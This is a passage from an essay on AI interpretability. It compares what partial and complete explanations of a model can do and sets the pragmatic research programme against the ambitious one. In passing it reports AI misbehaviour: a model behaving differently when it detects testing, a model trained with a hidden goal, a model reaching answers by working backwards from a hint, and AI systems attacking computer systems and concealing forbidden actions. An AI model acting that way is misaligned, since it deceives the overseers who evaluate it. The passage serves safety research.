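| Predict one output | Enough, if we can run it | Enough, and usually quicker | Enough if it covers that input |
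| Bound the worst case | Only with a proof or a search of all inputs | Enough, if explicit for this question | Only with a limit on what it leaves out |
| Notice a familiar answer reached in a new way | Enough, with the activations | No help | Often enough, with some false alarms |
| Change a behaviour | Helps us choose where to intervene | Shows what to change but not where | Often enough, if we test the result |
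| Audit against a rule | Only with a proof or a search of all inputs | Enough, if explicit for this rule | Can reveal a breach but rarely rule one out |

To predict one output, we can usually just run the model. An explanation is useful here if it takes less computation than the model, or if we can't run the model because we know the input only roughly.

A bound on the worst case must hold for every input. Sometimes the procedure itself makes this easy to prove. For example, each tent map takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns a number between 0 and 1, so a chain of tent maps, however long, never returns more than 1. If nobody can find an argument like this, we need a description that makes the extreme value easy to find, such as a list of linear pieces short enough to check.

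Sometimes a model gives an ordinary answer but reaches it in an unusual way, as Claude did when it worked backwards from a hint. If the hint is right, the answer is the same as a real calculation would give, so even a complete list of answers wouldn't show which method the model used. A partial account of the components that normally do the calculation could show this, if those components were inactive this time. But this check would also raise false alarms, because different sets of connections can carry out the same mechanism.

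Researchers may need to find only one thing inside a model to change its behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it saw signs that it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations that they could use to suppress this awareness and observe how the model behaved without it. They didn't have to explain how the model recognises a test. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about this work, Nanda (2025) pointed out that simple changes to the activations had worked better than more complex methods.

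An audit needs different evidence for different verdicts. One example is enough to prove that a model breaks a rule. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams, who didn't know the goal, to find it. A team could succeed with a very incomplete account of the model. Certifying that a model has no hidden goal is much harder, because the claim covers every input. Barez and colleagues warn that a model's own report can't establish that it has none.

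A rule that forbids a model to use certain information is easier to check, because it is enough to show that no path leads from that information to the output. The language models that translated the Breakout network showed this for the bricks. However, the model might still use the information indirectly if other inputs carry it.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree about which of these uses to aim for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards solving specific problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tasks in today's models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. Nanda and colleagues recommend starting with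 the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only if those fail. They still see a place for research driven by curiosity, but suggest giving it a time limit and checking the results on a proxy task.

Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators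 often need to know what a model was considering when it acted, and a partial description can be enough for that.

Leo Gao defends the older goal in a personal post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on in a model, and that researchers are finding simpler circuits that pass stricter tests of faithfulness. According to Barez and colleagues, Gao proposes starting with loose standards and tightening them as methods improve, and accepts that current tools fall far short of complete understanding. Goodfire argues in *On optimism for interpretability* that engineers can build even the most advanced AI systems to be understandable. As an interpretability company, Goodfire has a commercial interest in this view, but it admits that the tools may not arrive before superintelligent models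 are widely deployed.

Supporters of the ambitious programme argue that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures. This is correct unless the partial account comes with a limit on what it leaves out. But knowing a model's complete procedure may not rule them out either. Someone can understand every line of the Collatz program and still not know whether it stops for every input, and a researcher who had fully reverse-engineered a model could be in the same position. They would still need a proof, or a description that gives the answer directly.

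The pragmatic programme avoids this difficulty by choosing uses for which partial descriptions are enough. But success on a proxy task may not carry over to the real problem. In the audit experiment, the researchers had planted the goal themselves, and a goal that developed during ordinary training might be harder to find. Similarly, Friedman and colleagues' simplified models matched the originals on familiar inputs but often diverged from them on new ones.

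Some researchers combine the two programmes by changing the models, for example by training networks with far fewer connections so that circuits are easier to trace. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether this can lead to complete understanding. Suzuki and Wang's inequality applies to these networks too, so if one of them confidently and correctly answers a million unrelated questions, its complete explanation will be long, however neatly its parts are arranged.
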